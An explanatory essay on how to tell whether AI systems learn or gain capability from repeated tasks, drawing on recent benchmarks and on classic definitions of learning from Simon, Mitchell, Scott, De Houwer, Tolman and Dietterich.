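# Measuring Capability Change in AI Systems by Performance on Repeated Tasks

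## Systems, tasks and three ways of repeating a test

To find out whether an AI system's abilities change over time, researchers often give it a task, give it the same task or a related one later, and compare the scores. A higher score on the later test may mean that the system has learned something, but it can also have other causes. The main difficulty is telling the possible causes apart.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set a task that makes the difficulty concrete. An agent, which is an AI system that works through a task by taking a series of actions, must answer forty questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are cryptic abbreviations ("prc" for price, "vrf" for a verified purchase). Prices of electronics appear in whole cents and all other prices in dollars, and nobody tells the agent so. Before each answer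 it may run up to 15 exploratory queries on the database. In the authors' sketch of what learning would look like, the agent gets by on a quarter of the queries by the tenth question. (The figure illustrates the idea; nobody measured it.)

An agent that did this may have learned how the database works. The eighth question asks for the number of verified purchases in the electronics data, and an agent that already knows the right table and column can answer it with one query, while an agent starting from nothing needs two or three. Or the later questions may be easier. Asawa and colleagues point out that a rising curve is a reliable sign of learning only when all the questions are equally hard, which in practice they are not. Chance also affects the number of queries, because language models choose their words partly at random, and the same agent may need three queries on one run and six on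 the next. The researchers therefore ran nearly every system five times on each task, reshuffling the questions where the task allowed it, and averaged the results.

The database task allows one final answer per question, but many tests let a system resubmit failed work, and an extra attempt can raise a score by itself. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments, tested 17 systems on the whole set twice, once with a single submission per assignment and once with feedback after a failure and a chance to resubmit. Sixteen of the 17 completed more assignments with feedback and resubmission, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. The paper notes that this comparison measures the feedback and the extra attempt together. Measuring what the systems had retained from earlier tasks would require a further run in which each system starts every task with its accumulated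 knowledge wiped.

### The parts of a system and where a change can sit

A present-day AI system is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and how training adjusts them until the model's output is useful. Developers train the model in large rounds before release. Telling the model in a chat that it did well does not change its weights.

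While it produces an answer, the model can also draw on its context, which is the text it has as input at that moment, such as the instructions, the question and the conversation so far. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles this context and carries out the actions the model calls for. For example, when the model writes a database query, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context. The harness also manages the saved state, which is whatever the system keeps from earlier attempts outside the weights, such as notes, old transcripts or stored procedures. "System" here means the model, its context, the harness, the saved state and any tools. Asawa and colleagues also use the word for the whole unit under test.

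If the agent in the database example improves, then, the change may sit in the weights or in the saved state. *Continual Learning Exam* writes both possibilities in one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is the saved state, and e is the experience available at step n. U is the procedure that turns the old weights and state into new ones. In a system with fixed weights, U leaves θₙ unchanged and updates only s.

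A developer can also change the harness itself, which can greatly affect the score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar interactive environments with one harness and 99.9% with another. The lower-scoring harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The other preserved the model's internal reasoning state between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse earlier work. Each score measures the model and harness together, so neither can be attributed to the model alone.

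A richer harness does not always help either. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* kept the weights fixed and added tools, stored skills and specialist helper agents in stages. Some systems then did worse on tasks they had solved before the additions, and the largest loss was 34.7%.

### Why a model with fixed weights can improve, and why by default it does not

Most agents in use run on fixed weights, because continual retraining is costly and complicated. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that any adaptation therefore has to come through the input. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a bare model has to hold all its continuity in a short-lived prompt, which is lost when the session ends. In a stateless run, the agent starts each question with an empty context, so it cannot improve from one question to the next, however good its model is.

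The simplest remedy is to leave the earlier questions, queries and results in the context, which makes the run stateful. At question ten, the model can then read that electronics prices are in cents, much as if a user had told it. *Agent Memory* (2026) calls this the natural baseline, but adds that a long-running agent accumulates far more material than a context can hold. Designers therefore store the material elsewhere and have the harness fetch the relevant part. In *Memento-Skills*, for example, the agent retrieves a stored skill that fits the new task, applies it, and then rewrites it based on the result.

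In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights stored verdicts on its past work, along with corrections. With Mistral Large, its success rate on a single trial was 2.6 times that of a comparison system that looked things up in a fixed set of documents. The paper also reports successes on 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

Whether this means the model has learned anything is open to dispute. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that an ability gained in this way lasts only as long as something supplies the saved state, and that assisted performance differs from competence without assistance. This seems right about the model, but it has less force against a claim about the system, since the saved notes are part of the system and a user who never deletes them benefits every time.

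Some research systems do change their weights in use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one called TMEM that updates a small set of additional weights during a task. Such changes are hard to inspect and reverse. An operator has no way to delete one fact from a matrix of weights as they could delete a line from a file of notes. Neither *Continual Learning Bench* nor *Continual Learning Exam* tested such a system, so their results concern what systems do with their context and saved state. Weight updates may also turn out to be unnecessary. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out the optimists' case that a large enough context might simply hold the six months or more of experience that employees are said to need to become productive.

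### Performance, capability and budget

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule that assigns each system a number, called its score. In the database task, a wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the query budget that the agent used. With a budget of 15 queries, a correct answer scores 0.8 if the agent used three and 0.2 if it used twelve. An agent could answer all forty questions correctly and still score close to zero if it used 14 queries on each. The score may therefore rise because the agent uses fewer queries, even if the set of questions it can answer stays the same.

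The score records performance, which is what a system did on a given task under given conditions. Capability is what the system can do reliably, under stated conditions and within a stated budget. Evaluators infer capability from performance rather than observing it directly, so they can overestimate or underestimate it.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives an example of each error. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has systems play a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness and scores them on how many of 21 objectives they achieve. It wanted to see whether systems could learn to plan routes and manage a limited deck of cards. GPT-6 Astra then produced a sudden jump in scores, helped by one card that bypasses much of that planning. This was legal play, and the best human player had used the same card. But the score had become poor evidence of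 the capability Epoch AI wanted to measure, and in September 2026 the institute removed the card from the test.

Scores can also understate what a system can do. The harness in this test summarizes older context once the text reaches a set length. When Epoch AI set that length at 250,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) rather than near the model's maximum, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher. The same change lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 11.9 points, so testing both models at only one of these settings would have underrated one of them.

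The budget is the limit on the time, tokens, actions, attempts or money a system can use for the task, and a capability claim means little without it. In the standard version of Epoch AI's test, a system plays the game ten times, and the better of its last two results counts. This raises the average score even for a player who has learned nothing, because the better of two uneven results is on average higher than a single result. Epoch AI previously used the mean of the final playthroughs, so part of any difference between old and new scores may come from the change in scoring.

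### Three kinds of repetition

"Testing again" covers three different procedures, and a rise in the score means something different in each.

An evaluator can set the identical task again. The difficulty then stays the same, so easier questions can't explain a higher score. In Epoch AI's board game test, for example, systems replay the same opening segment of the game. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported roughly flat scores across as many as thirty playthroughs. By October, some frontier systems achieved two or three more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more in one setting. These gains show that practice helped with this game, but not whether the systems learned anything useful elsewhere, because a good record of one task (which route to take, which cards to choose) can raise the score on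 that task alone.

The database questions, by contrast, are all different but share a structure. The answer to question three doesn't help with question ten, but knowing that electronics prices are in cents may help. Improvement across such a sequence is therefore better evidence that the system has learned something general than improvement on an identical task. The structure must be one the model could not have learned in training, because otherwise a strong model will score well from the start and have no room to improve. Because the questions differ in difficulty, the evaluator also needs a stateless run of the same system on the same questions for comparison. Unlike repeating an identical task, this design can also test whether an agent revises what it has learned. After question 20, Asawa and colleagues rename one table and reformat some columns, so some of the agent's notes become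 false and its performance will fall if it keeps relying on them.

Finally, an evaluator can keep the test and change the system, by giving the same benchmark to successive versions. Most published charts of AI progress are made this way. This method measures the difference between versions, but by itself it doesn't show whether a system learns in use. In Epoch AI's July results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored the earlier GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the newer models scored higher from their first playthroughs of the game and improved no more with practice than the older ones had. The cause of a rise between versions is often hard to identify because the weights and the harness may both have changed, and sometimes the test has too. Epoch AI revised its method three times between July and September 2026, and warns against directly comparing scores from the original method with those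 from the first revision.

The distinction between a better new version and a system that improves in use matters for safety testing. Developers test for dangerous abilities before they release a system, and the value of these tests depends on the system staying roughly the same afterward. Epoch AI notes that a system able to learn unfamiliar tasks in use could gain dangerous abilities after release, which the earlier tests could not have found. The problem remains even when a system's weights are fixed. The agent in *Learning on the Job* had the same weights before and after it solved those 22 tasks, and an evaluator who tested it with an empty memory could have recorded that it was unable to solve any of them.

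## How learning has been defined

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined learning in 1983 by improvement on a repeated test. Paul Scott's *Learning* (1983) quotes his definition: learning is "any change in a system" that lets it do better the second time, either on the same task or on another from the same population, meaning the set of tasks from which the evaluator draws. Lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, *Learning* (2004), quote Simon differently, saying the changes must enable the system to work "more efficiently and more effectively the next time". Read strictly, this wording requires both, so an agent that gives the same answers in fewer steps would not have learned. Under the wording Scott quotes, the same agent would have learned if fewer steps count as better.

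Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* made the evaluator's choices explicit. His definition, which Riddle (1999) reproduces in her lecture notes, requires the evaluator to specify some experience E, a class of tasks T and a performance measure P. A program learns from E, relative to T and P, if its results on T, as measured by P, improve with E.

The agent with the unfamiliar review database can serve as an example. Suppose that it answers every question correctly from the start, that it needs twelve of its 15 queries for each early question and three for each later one, and that it has noted along the way that electronics prices are in cents. E is the first twenty questions, with the queries and their results. The verdict now depends on the other two blanks (the figures are invented):

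| Tasks T | Measure P | Before E | After E | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about this database | Score with a deduction for each query | 0.2 | 0.8 | Learned |
| Questions about this database | Share of correct answers | 100% | 100% | Did not learn |
| Questions about another shop's database, with all prices in dollars | Share of correct answers | 100% | 75% | Got worse |

In the last row, the agent applies its note about cents to electronics prices, where the note is false, and gets every question wrong. The agent and its note are the same in all three rows, so whether it has learned depends on which T and P are chosen. A published claim that a system "learns" is incomplete without them.

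The words "improve with" in the definition are also imprecise. Results can improve alongside experience merely because later questions are easier, so the definition is useful only if it requires E to cause the improvement.

### Scott's objections

Scott thought that learning should not be defined by improvement. When he puts a new blade in his razor, he shaves better the next time, but nobody would call the change of blade learning. AI developers often make similar changes, such as putting a newer model in an old harness or allowing a larger query budget, and these can raise a score. Mitchell's definition avoids this objection if it is read causally, because experience must then cause the improvement, and a new blade is not experience.

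Scott also gives cases of learning without improvement. One sentence in his paper tells the reader that he was born on a Tuesday, and it is hard to think of any task this would help with. Excluding useless facts from the definition would not work, because a fact can become useful later. A visitor to a strange town may notice the public library and have no use for knowing where it is until a passer-by asks the way there. Whether the visitor learned something on first seeing the library can't depend on whether somebody asks later.

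A defender of Mitchell could reply that some task T would always reveal what was learned. If the task is to name the day of the week Scott was born, a reader of the paper succeeds every time and a guesser one time in seven. This task works only because the evaluator knew what the reader had learned and chose it to match. An evaluator who doesn't know what a system has learned may well choose tasks on which that learning makes no difference.

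Scott's last case is Arthur Samuel's early checkers program, which learned by adjusting the coefficients of a formula. When it learned by playing weak opponents, it got better at beating them but worse at beating strong ones. Games against both kinds of opponent belong to the same population of tasks, so Simon's definition can be used to conclude either that the program learned or that it did not. Scott explains the decline by interpreting the formula as a model of the opponent, based on the assumption that the opponent looks ahead and tries to win pieces. On this reading, a program that has played only weak opponents has a model of weak play, which is inaccurate for strong opponents.

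He instead defines learning as "the organization of experience". A system learns when it builds a retrievable representation of its past dealings with its environment, meaning one that the system itself can find and interpret. Improvement is not part of this definition. By this definition, the Tuesday reader and Samuel's program have both learned, and the man with the razor has not.

Measuring performance is enough to tell whether a system is more useful than before, but it seems not to be enough to tell why, since a better tool and a lesson can produce the same rise in score. Scott's definition also depends on performance. If an agent's notes file contains the line "electronics prices are in cents", the line counts as learned only if the agent can find and use it, which shows only in what the agent does. Evaluators rely on behaviour even more when knowledge is stored in weights, because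 there is no line to read. Scott remarks that the behaviour of Samuel's program against weak opponents was a strong hint of what it had learned, and that few readers would work this out from a single reading of Samuel's paper. A claim of learning is much safer with evidence of both what a system has stored and what it can do.

### A definition by cause

Psychologists have also disagreed about whether to define learning by changes in behaviour. In *What is learning?* (2013), De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors divide existing definitions into functional ones, which treat learning as a change in behaviour due to experience, and mechanistic ones, which treat it as a change inside the organism. They reject mechanistic definitions mainly because nobody can easily verify such a change, since researchers don't know exactly what changes in the organism or how to detect it. They define learning functionally,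 as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment.

A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as an event that recurs, two events that go together, or an action and its result. Somebody who jumps at a loud bang changes their behaviour because of an experience, but has learned nothing, because a single bang is not a regularity. De Houwer and colleagues add that the change need not be an improvement. Samuel's program therefore learned, because the opponents it had met changed how it played, whether or not its results improved.

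The most important word in the definition is "result". Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and this reflex later disappears. The baby has learned if the reflex disappears because many things have touched the palm, but not if it disappears because the brain matures by itself. A researcher can't tell which by watching the baby, and would have to vary the amount of stimulation while holding the rest constant. Similarly, when a dog salivates at a light that has repeatedly come with food, the cause may be the pairing or the food alone. To find out, a researcher can give a second dog as many lights and as much food, but never together. For an AI agent, the stateless run serves as this kind of control.

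The definition was meant for organisms, but *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* extends it to other systems, including machines. According to *Machine Psychology*, the extension replaces the organism's "response" with a "state transition", such as a rat's move from exploring its cage to pressing a lever. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer justified the functional approach by saying that different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, which makes them hard to compare if learning is defined by storage. The functional approach is useful for AI because an agent that rewrites its notes and one that updates its weights can both learn in the functional sense, and an evaluator can give them the same test.

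The complaint against mechanistic definitions has less force for AI systems, because anyone with access to a model can easily detect a change by comparing its weights before and after and reading its saved notes. Determining what the change does is harder, and the evaluator still has to study behaviour to do it.

### Learning that the score does not show

A functional definition has a problem with learning that has not yet affected behaviour. The classic case is a 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, which Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) describe in their review, *Learning Versus Performance*. Three groups of rats entered a maze daily for 17 days. One group found food in the goal box every time. Another never did, and the experimenters took these rats out when they reached the box. The third group found no food until day 11, then found it every day. Until day 11, it made about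 as many errors as the group that never found food. Then its errors dropped at once to about the level of the group that had found food from the start.

Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* notes that each rat had one trial a day. The late-fed group had caught up by day 12. One meal is too little to teach a rat a maze that had taken the regularly fed rats many days, so the late-fed rats must have learned the layout earlier and had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning. The learning was perhaps not completely hidden, since Ormrod (2008) points out that both unfed groups had improved somewhat before day 11, but that gradual improvement doesn't explain the sudden drop in errors.

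De Houwer and colleagues think their definition still holds here, because a cause may precede its effect by days. The rats' exploration in the first ten days can therefore be the cause of the change on day 12. De Houwer and colleagues concede that an observer can claim learning only after seeing behaviour change at least once. *Learning: One definition to rule them all?* instead defines learning as a change in a system's "behavioral potential". By that definition, the rats had learned before their behaviour showed it. For an evaluator, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, because potential can be observed only when something prompts the behaviour.

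Soderstrom and Bjork base their definitions of performance and learning on such results. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates. Learning is the relatively permanent change that supports later retention and transfer. Performance can improve without learning, or fail to improve when learning has occurred.

Once a score reaches its maximum, it cannot show further learning. In a 1929 experiment by Krueger, two groups studied lists of words until they could recall them all. One group stopped there, and the other continued for the same number of rounds again. The second group's scores could not rise during the extra rounds, but it recalled more than the first group on tests up to 28 days later. Similarly, if a model solves a benchmark perfectly on its first attempt, the benchmark cannot show any later learning.

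Conversely, practice can raise performance only temporarily. Bjork (1999) warns that some training conditions bring quick improvement but poor retention or poor transfer to related tasks, leading learners to misjudge their progress. Practising one thing repeatedly in a block usually helps in the short term, while spreading the practice out usually helps in the long term. In a study commissioned by the British postal service, workers learned the keystrokes for typing postcodes more effectively when their practice was spread over more days. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

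These ideas need care when applied to AI systems. People forget gradually, whereas a stored note remains available in full until somebody deletes it, the harness condenses it, or the retrieval step fails to fetch it. When retrieval fails, an agent may answer as if it had no note, even though the right one is stored. This closely parallels a distinction Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone drew, which Soderstrom and Bjork also cite, between what is in memory and what a person can retrieve from it at a given moment.

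A flat curve therefore does not prove that a system learned nothing. The systems whose scores stayed roughly flat in Epoch AI's July test may still have learned facts about the board game that they had no way to turn into objectives. But latent learning should not be used to explain every flat result. Tolman and Honzik could claim it because the rats' errors fell after food was put in the box. A claim that an AI system has learned more than its score shows needs a similar test.

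### What it is for a model to have a capability

If scores are an unreliable guide to learning, they may be an unreliable guide to capability too. Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, which is an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity is expressed on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, arguing that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has a capacity. A child may misread the question and so fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs. A base model, which hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer such a test in the required format but still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists other causes of misleading failures, such as incidental demands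 of the task and limits on computation.

Success can also mislead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a complaint by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin that evaluators often treat a good score as proof of competence. Its example is BERT, an earlier language model, which was tested on whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied in part on a shortcut, the rule that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing all its words, by which "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat".

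Harding and Sharadin offer an account of capability meant to handle both errors. They start from what they believe engineers generally assume, which is that a model can do something if there are some conditions (a prompt, a way of sampling its output) under which it does it reliably. This assumption allows for failures under bad conditions, but it doesn't rule out success by coincidence. For example, a model prompted to answer 57 to every question would get 23 + 34 right every time without doing any addition.

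One definition of capability adapts an old proposal from the philosophy of human action, that a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. On this definition, a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across test cases when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. Producing such output is called "trying" for short, without any claim about intentions. To test for trying, an evaluator changes the input in ways that matter to X and in ways that don't. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when "what is 23 + 34" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34". The evaluator throws out the answers that fail this test and counts successes among the rest.

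If coincidental successes are left out, this splits a score into two factors:

success rate = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

A model that attempts half the tasks and succeeds at 80% of its attempts scores 40%. If further training makes it attempt 90% of the tasks, and it still succeeds at 80% of its attempts, it scores 72%. On the conditional account, its capability has not changed, but an evaluator comparing only the two scores would report a large gain. By the same reasoning, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may keep the capability to fulfil them.

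The account has difficulties, several of which are acknowledged in the original paper. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the test has few harmless changes to use. Behaviour alone may not settle which explanation of an output is best. If a model makes very few attempts, its successes are weak evidence. And if training ensured that no prompt could get the model to attempt some harmful task, most people would say that it had lost the capability, even though "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true.

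A further difficulty, which matters more for repeated tests, is that Harding and Sharadin's account can't describe change. They identify a model with its weights and architecture, and count the prompt and most of the surrounding software among the conditions. The agent in *Learning on the Job* came to solve tasks it had failed before, with its weights unchanged. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model had the capability all along, because it would have succeeded at any time with the right notes in its context. Nor could it have acquired a capability through training, because they treat a model with changed weights as a different model. No model ever acquires a capability on this account, though it may still be a good account of what a model can do at one moment.

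The remedy is to attribute the capability to the whole system, including its saved state. Harding and Sharadin's account allows this, because software that stays fixed across all tests may count as part of the model. The phrase "some set of conditions" must then also be narrowed to conditions that the system will meet or can produce for itself within its budget. This excludes a perfect set of notes that only an evaluator could have written.

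### When an improvement is an acquired capability

An improvement may reasonably be called an acquired capability if experience caused it, the system retains it, and it holds reliably on new cases. Each condition must be made more specific before anyone can check it.

To establish that experience caused a change in capability, the evaluator has to name the experience and show that the same system does worse without it, under the same budget and on equally hard tasks. Simon observed that a program can pass its knowledge to any number of others by simple copying, which no human expert can do. An agent that receives another agent's notes gains the capability without the experience, so it has not learned in Scott's sense, but a safety tester should treat it exactly like the agent that did.

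A claim of retention should specify how long the improvement lasts and whether it must persist to the next question, into a new session, or after a long context is condensed. An agent that loses its gain when the session closes has improved only within that session, which may be enough for some uses, such as a single afternoon's work.

New cases are tasks from the population that the system has not seen before. Testing on them helps the evaluator avoid mistaking a stored answer for a skill. The example of the agent with its note about cents showed that not just any task will do, so the evaluator has to name the population in advance. The reliability required also varies. A bookkeeping agent that is right half the time is useless, whereas even one success at designing a novel toxin may be unacceptable.

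The database agent could meet all of these criteria. It needs fewer queries because of the questions it answered earlier, the saving lasts as long as its notes do, and it extends to questions the agent has never seen. But the agent's answers were correct from the start, and it now only reaches them with fewer queries. Thomas Dietterich's distinction between better computational performance and new knowledge applies here, and the score alone does not show which the agent has gained.

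## Working faster versus being able to do more

Dietterich's *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986) distinguishes gaining new knowledge from using old knowledge faster. This required a way to describe what a program knows without regard to how fast it works, which Dietterich took from *The Knowledge Level*, Allen Newell's 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

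### What an ideal agent knows

Engineers can describe a computer as circuits that carry voltages, or as a program that manipulates symbols, and a programmer needs to know almost nothing about the circuits. Newell proposed a level of description above the program, called the knowledge level. An observer at this level describes a system only by its goals, the actions it can take and what it knows. The observer predicts the system's behaviour using the principle of rationality, which is that an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. "Knowledge" means whatever the observer has to attribute to the system for these predictions to work, whether or not it matches anything stored inside.

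Dietterich illustrates this with a monkey in a room with a chair and some bananas that hang out of reach. Suppose the monkey wants the bananas, can push and climb the chair, and knows it could grasp them from on top of the chair. An observer can predict that the monkey will push the chair under the bananas and climb up, whether the monkey reasons out the plan or just follows a habit. The prediction also assumes that a monkey that knows what each step does knows what the whole plan does. Dietterich states this as an axiom called knowledge closure, which says that an agent knows everything that follows deductively from what it knows.

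The axiom causes no problems in the monkey example, but it is unrealistic for chess. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so an agent with knowledge closure would play perfectly from its first game. No physical machine could do the necessary computation. Dietterich accepted this because he wanted an ideal to measure real systems against.

He then defined two kinds of learning. Let K₁ be what a system knows at one time and K₂ what it knows later. Knowledge-level learning has occurred if K₂ determines the truth or falsity of every statement that K₁ did, and of at least one that K₁ did not. The system may reverse an earlier answer, provided it also answers a question it previously could not. Forgetting does not count as knowledge-level learning. Symbol-level learning is "improvement in computational performance" that leaves the knowledge-level description unchanged.

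These definitions are hard to apply to a program whose knowledge nobody can list. *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a later chapter in which Dietterich corrected the 1986 paper, therefore bases the description on behaviour. The observer asks what the system would do if it had unlimited computing before each action. If practice does not change the answer, the system has learned only at the symbol level.

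### Three programs

Dietterich applied his definitions to programs of the time, including LEX, which solved integrals. LEX started with the standard rules of integration, such as taking a constant outside the integral, and tried them in every sequence, beginning with the shortest. After each solution, it examined which uses of a rule had led to the answer and formed heuristics about when to try that rule. It became faster with practice, but given enough time and memory, it could have solved every solvable problem before it had any heuristics, so its learning was symbol-level.

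MRS was a database that could draw logical conclusions. If a user told it that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it could conclude that Socrates is mortal. It could not determine whether Homer is mortal, however long it computed, until the user added that Homer is a man. This change is knowledge-level learning, although Dietterich notes that people do not usually think of databases as learning systems.

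AQ11 drew conclusions that its examples did not imply. If a user labeled a small red square and a large black circle as pretty, and a small black circle as not pretty, AQ11 might conclude that everything large or red is pretty. The rule "everything large or square is pretty" fits these examples just as well, but a small red circle is pretty only under the first rule. AQ11 was built to prefer general rules with few alternatives, and both rules satisfy that preference equally.

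Dietterich shows that an observer can describe what AQ11 learned about the pretty objects as deduction, by supposing that it had suitable beliefs from the start. But AQ11 also inferred rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. Describing that as deduction would require supposing that AQ11 had known something about soybeans all along, which Dietterich thought absurd. It is more natural to say that AQ11 knew nothing about soybeans at first, and that its knowledge grew by a leap that its earlier knowledge and the examples did not justify.

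A leap of this kind can be wrong, as when the database agent generalised from a few electronics prices to its note about cents, which then misled it in another shop's database. By these definitions, a system can therefore learn at the knowledge level and do worse on a test.

### Where the system ends

Whether a program has gained knowledge also depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. LEX formed its heuristics by generalising from examples, much as AQ11 did, and Dietterich argues that one part of it did gain knowledge. The part that analyses solutions and stores heuristics could not at first provide any guidance on when to use a rule, but later it could. He argues that the program as a whole gained no knowledge, because it outputs only finished solutions, which it could always have produced.

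In the rewritten chapter, Dietterich writes that a single memory unit learns at the knowledge level if the boundary encloses only that unit, since its output depends on what went into it. If the boundary encloses the entire universe, all learning becomes symbol-level because nothing can enter from outside.

The same choice arises for the database agent. If the database is outside the boundary, the agent has learned at the knowledge level, because the fact about cents came from outside and the agent could not have reasoned its way to it. If the database is inside, the system already contained the fact and has only found a quicker way to use it. A sensible rule is to draw the boundary around whatever the agent would take with it to other work, which includes its notes but not the shop's database. By that rule the agent has gained knowledge, even though it answered every question correctly from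 the start.

A chess grandmaster is a harder case because the axiom of knowledge closure implies that a beginner who has just heard the rules already knows how to play perfectly. The grandmaster's years of study would then have added no knowledge. Dietterich found this "very unsatisfying", so he again divides the system. One part knows the rules and could in principle search through every possible game. The other is a large store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions, and it gains knowledge as the grandmaster studies.

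This explains what has grown, but it doesn't change the conclusion about the grandmaster as a whole. The problem seems to come more from assuming unlimited computing than from where the boundary is drawn. A beginner's knowledge of perfect play would never show in a game anyone could finish. With any realistic amount of computing, the grandmaster has gained a great deal of capability.

### How speed becomes competence

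A search budget can greatly affect whether a system can solve a task. Suppose a solution lies ten steps away and the system has three options at each step. An exhaustive search has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths at its last level. If practice gives the system heuristics that rule out bad options, leaving it with effectively 1.5 options per step, that number falls to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the system must search the whole level and can search at most 10,000 paths, practice has turned an impossible task into an easy one. With no limit, the system could solve the task both before and after practice.

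A search limited to 10,000 paths can go eight steps deep with three options per step, or 22 steps deep with an average of 1.5. Making the computer three times as fast would help much less. It could search 30,000 paths in the same time, which is enough for nine steps instead of eight with three options per step.

Dietterich uses the sorting of a list to explain where such savings come from. A crude program could sort ten numbers by generating all 3,628,800 possible orders and testing each one until it finds the numbers in ascending order. But a list can pass this test only if the smallest number comes first. If the program puts that number first before generating any orders, only 362,880 remain. Doing the same for every later position gives a standard sorting method that needs only 45 comparisons. The program could already recognise a sorted list, and it improved by using this knowledge earlier.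 Dietterich suggests that all improvements to such generate-and-test programs work in this way.

### Success plotted against budget

An evaluator can look for the difference by testing a system at several budgets, before and after practice, and plotting the share of tasks it solves at each. The figures here are invented:

| Budget (paths searched) | Before practice | After practice: faster | After practice: higher ceiling |
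|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The faster system now achieves with each budget what it used to achieve with ten times as much. On a graph, its curve has shifted to the left but still levels off at 80%, as we would expect from a gain in efficiency. In the last column, the system does about as well as before on small budgets, but it also solves tasks that it used to fail on every budget, so its curve levels off higher. This suggests new competence.

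An evaluator who tested only at 10,000 paths would report a gain of 30 percentage points for the faster system and 5 for the other. At 1,000,000 paths, the evaluator would report no gain for the faster system and 15 points for the other. Most published scores come from a single budget, so readers can't tell from them which kind of gain has occurred.

The horizontal axis can show any other kind of budget, such as the number of attempts. The curve then plots pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

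### Where the test fails

No experiment has an unlimited budget, so nobody observes the true ceiling. Suppose the 20% of tasks that the system in the table could not solve before practice require 20 steps each. With three options per step, each task has about 3.5 billion paths, far more than the system could search with the largest budget tested, so the curve looks flat at 80%. If heuristics then cut the options to 1.5 per step, about 3,300 paths remain per task, and the system solves these tasks easily. The ceiling appears to rise to 100%, although the system has gained no information beyond what its original rules implied.

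Dietterich acknowledges that nobody can give a program infinite time and memory, but says that inspecting the program often shows whether more computing would change what it does. LEX, for example, tries every sequence of rules, so it will eventually find any solution that exists. He also quotes Newell's example of a chess program that can't avoid a tie because it contains no knowledge of repeated positions, so more search would not help. A language model is much harder to assess this way, because nobody can tell from its weights what it would do with a thousand times the computing budget. An evaluator can still report the largest budget tested, without claiming that the model could do no more with a larger one.

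The choice of budget can also hide new knowledge. The database agent has learned that some prices are in cents, but if the horizontal axis shows the number of database queries, its curve shifts left and its ceiling stays at 100%, as if it had only become more efficient. The new knowledge is hidden because queries bring in information, whereas Dietterich's definition allows only unlimited computation. To apply the definition, an evaluator would limit the agent to one query and give it unlimited time to think. An agent without notes would then fail most questions because it could not guess the tables and columns, while an agent with good notes could answer many of them, so the ceiling would rise.

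Chance causes a problem at the other end of the curve, because with enough attempts even a model that is guessing will produce the right answer to a question with few possible answers. If one correct answer among all the attempts counts as success, the ceiling may be 100% before any practice, and learning could not raise it.

Rosenbloom and Aasman, in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, discuss an extreme version of this situation. They imagine a system that can generate every possible statement but believes none of them. In a sense it already contains all knowledge, and it learns when an example gives it reason to believe one statement rather than another. In a milder case, a system believes dolphins are fish, and somebody tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. It could explain this by supposing that dolphins are mammals, an explanation it could have constructed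 earlier but had no grounds to believe. An evaluator should therefore score the answer the system finally commits to, because producing a correct answer somewhere among a thousand attempts shows much less knowledge than choosing it.

### Shortcuts that add knowledge

In the 1980s, researchers studied explanation-based learning, a method for speeding up programs. The program starts with a theory of its task, solves an example, uses the theory to explain why the solution was correct, and stores the essential conditions as a shortcut. Dietterich describes a program that judges whether one object can safely stand on another. Given an object with a volume of 3 and a density of 2 that can stand on one with a volume of 5 and a density of 4, the program might derive the rule that an object can stand on any other whose volume times density is greater. The program could already work out the answer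 for any pair from its theory, so the rule only makes it faster.
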